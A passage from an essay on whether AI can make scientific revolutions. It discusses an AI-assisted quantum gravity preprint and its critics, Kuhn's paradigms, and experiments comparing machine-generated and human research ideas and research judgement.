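The average of *s* is the entropy that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found in the 1970s. Chandrasekaran argues that log *Z* is only a small correction. For a large black hole of fixed mass, he finds that the correction is 106/45 times the logarithm of *s*, which matches an earlier calculation by the physicist Ashoke Sen. He also recovers Einstein's equations at large scales, along with their first quantum correction.

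In his acknowledgements, he writes that "several of the calculations and proofs" came out of a "detailed, back and forth collaboration" with Astra. It lasted many months and used about 400 million tokens. He doesn't specify there which calculations, or who thought of the clock. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), he had described his way of working in an October talk about a different problem: the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges whether an answer matters, while the agents develop calculations, try alternative approaches and review the arguments.

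If he worked in the same way on gravity, the starting point was his, though it had human predecessors. In *Quantum geometry of the null cone*, Wieland (2024) had already quantised data on light cones without assuming a background spacetime. In *Quantization of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces*, Ciambelli and Klinger (2026) did so for two such surfaces and glued them together at their shared corner, four months before Chandrasekaran's preprint.

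### What the critics said

The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim replied within a day. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist and thinks that the classical part of the paper, steps 1 and 2, looks sound. But he concludes that the paper doesn't come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. He proposes three checks for any such theory and thinks this one fails them all:

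- It should get the entropy of a black hole by counting microscopic states. Chandrasekaran takes the weights from an older mathematical argument instead. The formula for the entropy shows why this matters, because weights of e<sup>−*s*</sup> always give the average of *s* plus log *Z*. Whoever assumes the weights has therefore already assumed the main term.
- Its results should not depend on how we label the points of spacetime, a symmetry called diffeomorphism invariance. Oppenheim says that the paper imposes this symmetry as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies the axioms. Chandrasekaran uses the symmetry to prove that the number of states is finite, so that proof would be in doubt too.
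- It should turn into general relativity at large scales. According to Oppenheim, the argument for this relies on an operator for the energy that the paper never constructs.

Oppenheim also asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this approach and assess how the paper handled each. They listed 21 and judged that the paper solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven. He did not check every detail, though he knows the subject well enough to be confident of his conclusion. The physics blogger at atdotde, remarking that nobody has time to read papers any more, also discussed the preprint with Claude and decided in *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026) that important issues remained. The two reviews are not fully independent, because both used Claude.

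Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that Oppenheim defends a rival theory. He thinks starting from a classical theory and quantising it is doing physics backwards, so he was unlikely to welcome the approach. This is a reason to discount his general complaint, but not his claims about particular steps, which other physicists can check. Xataka also lists limits stated in the preprint: it covers only empty spacetime, one step in the argument about states is heuristic, and the theory currently offers nothing measurable.

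Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, was harsher, dismissing the preprint as worthless and a publicity stunt by OpenAI, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. He said he had looked through thousands of papers with similar claims about quantum gravity and none had held up. This is a fair reason to expect the paper to fail, but it doesn't identify a mistake. Woit had already accused OpenAI of misleading claims about physics. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he objected that the company had described some of its material as completing the Standard Model of particle physics, although the construction lacks the Higgs field that the model needs. He saw few of the new ideas he thinks such problems require.

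Rzeczpospolita also reports a partial defence from the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri. He thought the paper contained work that would once have taken years, and called it an interesting project whose outcome we should wait to see. He added that before AI it would have attracted less excitement but also milder criticism.

Chandrasekaran's preprint falls far short of the test that Deutsch accepted, in which a model works out quantum gravity and tells the story of how it did so. Physicists have not accepted the theory, a person seems to have chosen the problem and the assumptions, and the published story of the discovery is a few lines of acknowledgements. A complete record of the 400 million tokens might show that Astra contributed a decisive idea, or that it only did long calculations Chandrasekaran had planned.

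### Puzzles and revolutions

Craig and Chandrasekaran both took up programmes that had slowed or stopped. Few people had followed up Lüscher's work, and according to Oppenheim, the original attempt to quantise general relativity directly stalled in the 1980s. If a programme stalled because the calculations were too long, an AI system that can do them can get it moving again, but if the idea is wrong, the system will produce hundreds of pages that lead nowhere. Telling these cases apart takes judgement about problems, and the two sides now disagree mainly about whether machines can have that judgement.

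Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, gave the best-known account of how problems change. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he called most research, such as the search for a planet near Mercury, normal science. The scientists in a field share a paradigm, a set of past achievements that they treat as models for further work. They use the paradigm to judge which questions are worth asking and what an answer should look like, so their work resembles solving puzzles, which have a solution if the solver is clever enough. Some puzzles go unsolved for so long that scientists begin to doubt the paradigm. If the doubt spreads, the field enters a crisis, and a revolution, such as general relativity, may replace the paradigm with one that has different questions and standards.

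The results in the table look like normal science, except perhaps the last if it succeeds. AI systems have become extremely good at puzzles. In an October 2026 test, Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. But people set those problems, as they did in METR's tests of task length, so the test is evidence only about normal science.

Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, argues that human scientists no longer necessarily supply the main knowledge and creative ideas. He thinks the scientists' role can shrink to defining the objective, prompting the system and supervising it when they work with teams of AI agents. This is a generous estimate of what machines can do, but it still leaves the objective to a person. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, compares the change to the move from craft to factory, in which a person who did every step of the work comes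 to supervise a process. He says it remains unproven whether AI can produce a paradigm shift.

### From laws back to predictions

Shalyt and colleagues argue that AI in physics has been moving away from revolutions. They divide the history of physics into three rough stages. Ancient astronomers such as the Babylonians found patterns that predicted events in the sky. Kepler and others found equations that fitted the data. Newton, Einstein and others then found principles from which such equations follow.

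According to Shalyt and colleagues, early AI programs such as BACON looked for equations, but later and more celebrated systems gave up equations for predictions. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and GraphCast predicts the weather from past weather without using the equations of fluid motion. They attribute this shift to incentives, since users want accuracy, and methods that rely on large amounts of data and computing have usually beaten methods that rely on human theories. They think a pure predictor can't have a crisis in Kuhn's sense, because engineers retrain it when its predictions fail, and it contains no stated principle for anyone to doubt.

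They acknowledge that their history is simplified. Kepler thought he was finding physical causes, and Maxwell reached his equations with the help of a mechanical model that physicists later abandoned. The trend in AI also depends on which systems they count. Their table includes formulas that language models found for amplitudes, and the physics results of 2026 consist of formulas and proofs, which are laws or arguments about laws. Language models may already have reversed the trend.

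Their other argument doesn't depend on the trend. They think machines can be creative, and they cite the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture as evidence. A system that can search widely enough can easily produce novel ideas. The hard part is to estimate which idea will be worth the effort, given how difficult it is to carry out, how useful it may become and whether anyone could test it. Good physicists often do this by feel and rarely write down how, so there is little text for a model to learn it from. Developers also train language models to give answers that people approve of, which pulls the models towards the consensus, whereas revolutionary ideas, like those Einstein held on to for years, look wrong to most experts at first.

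They suggest several remedies. One is a system that adopts temporary axioms, derives their consequences and revises the axioms when it meets a contradiction. This is close to Popper's conjecture and criticism, and would need only ordinary software. Another is to put AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws and see whether they find the laws. If they did, but found no new principles in the real world, the obstacle might lie in physics, because the remaining theories might be too complicated or impossible to test. In that case, the lack of scientific revolutions by AI would not be evidence for the gap view.

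### Ideas before and after the work

Researchers have tested how well machines propose research, though mostly in computer science, where projects take months rather than decades. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked 49 specialists in language processing to write research ideas, and had a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate ideas on the same topics. They rewrote all the ideas in one style to disguise their origin, and 79 specialists scored them. On a scale of 1 to 10, the machine's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The machine's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility. Only around 200 of the roughly 4,000 ideas it generated on each topic were distinct.

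A year later, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to test the ideas. They gave each researcher one idea at random, from either a person or the machine. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper, which other specialists reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. Scores fell significantly more for the machine's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The machine's lead disappeared, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

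So the model was better at proposing ideas that looked good than ideas that worked. That supports Shalyt and colleagues, who expect novelty to be easier than judgement. But the human ideas lost points too, so the experts who scored the proposals had also misjudged those. The model dates from 2024, so the size of the difference is out of date.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a much stronger model on a larger share of the work. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar outcome when they repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol, another company's model.

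Two cases are a small sample, and the judges, who had answered the same questions themselves, may have preferred their own approach. Still, the agents failed even though people had chosen the question for them. An open-ended project contains many smaller choices, such as which experiment would settle a doubt and when a result is strong enough to report. Agents that make those choices badly are unlikely to be good at choosing the question.

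### Learning what is worth doing

Defenders of the continuum view can reply that judgement about problems can also be learned. A chess program learns which positions are promising from the results of millions of games it plays. A machine could learn which research is promising in the same way, from the outcomes of past projects.

There is some evidence for this. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen, Si and colleagues further trained a language model on pairs of research ideas whose results were known. The model then predicted which of two new ideas would do better on a given test. In language processing it was right 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with 48.9 per cent for human experts. Neither the experts nor strong models without the special training did better than chance. So ordinary training on outcomes produced at least a modest form of the missing judgement.

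But the model was choosing between two ideas with a shared goal, and the results came quickly. Elsewhere in science, outcomes can take decades. Peter Higgs and others predicted a new particle in 1964, and physicists detected it in 2012. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected this until the 1960s. If a machine judged research programmes correctly 60 per cent of the time, researchers would need about 100 programmes with known outcomes to distinguish its judgement from guessing with reasonable confidence. If each programme took 40 years, the machine would get no feedback for 40 years, even if researchers ran all 100 at once.

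Human scientists learn to choose problems despite the same delay, so they must rely on quicker signs, such as a contradiction that goes away or a calculation that suddenly becomes simple. These signs can mislead, as Nordström's simple but wrong theories of gravity show. Scientists also learn from each other. Jeannot writes that a supervisor passes on a sense of which questions are worth asking, and that nobody can fully write this down. A machine that worked beside scientists for years might pick up some of it.

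Developers could avoid the wait by using historical problems, whose outcomes are already known. They could ask a model trained only on text from before a certain date which problems of that time were worth pursuing, and reward it for choosing those that proved fruitful. But if old documents on the right track are more likely to survive, as Gwern suggested, the model would be trained on too few of the dead ends.

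Kuhn's account raises a deeper problem for this plan, because a revolution can change what counts as success. In the eighteenth century, chemists thought that metals resembled one another because they all contained phlogiston. When Antoine Lavoisier replaced phlogiston with oxygen, he explained burning much better, but his theory did not explain why metals are alike. Chemists accepted it anyway, and for a long time few of them thought the question important. A machine that had learned from earlier chemists which questions a theory must answer would have rated Lavoisier's theory lower for leaving one of them unanswered.
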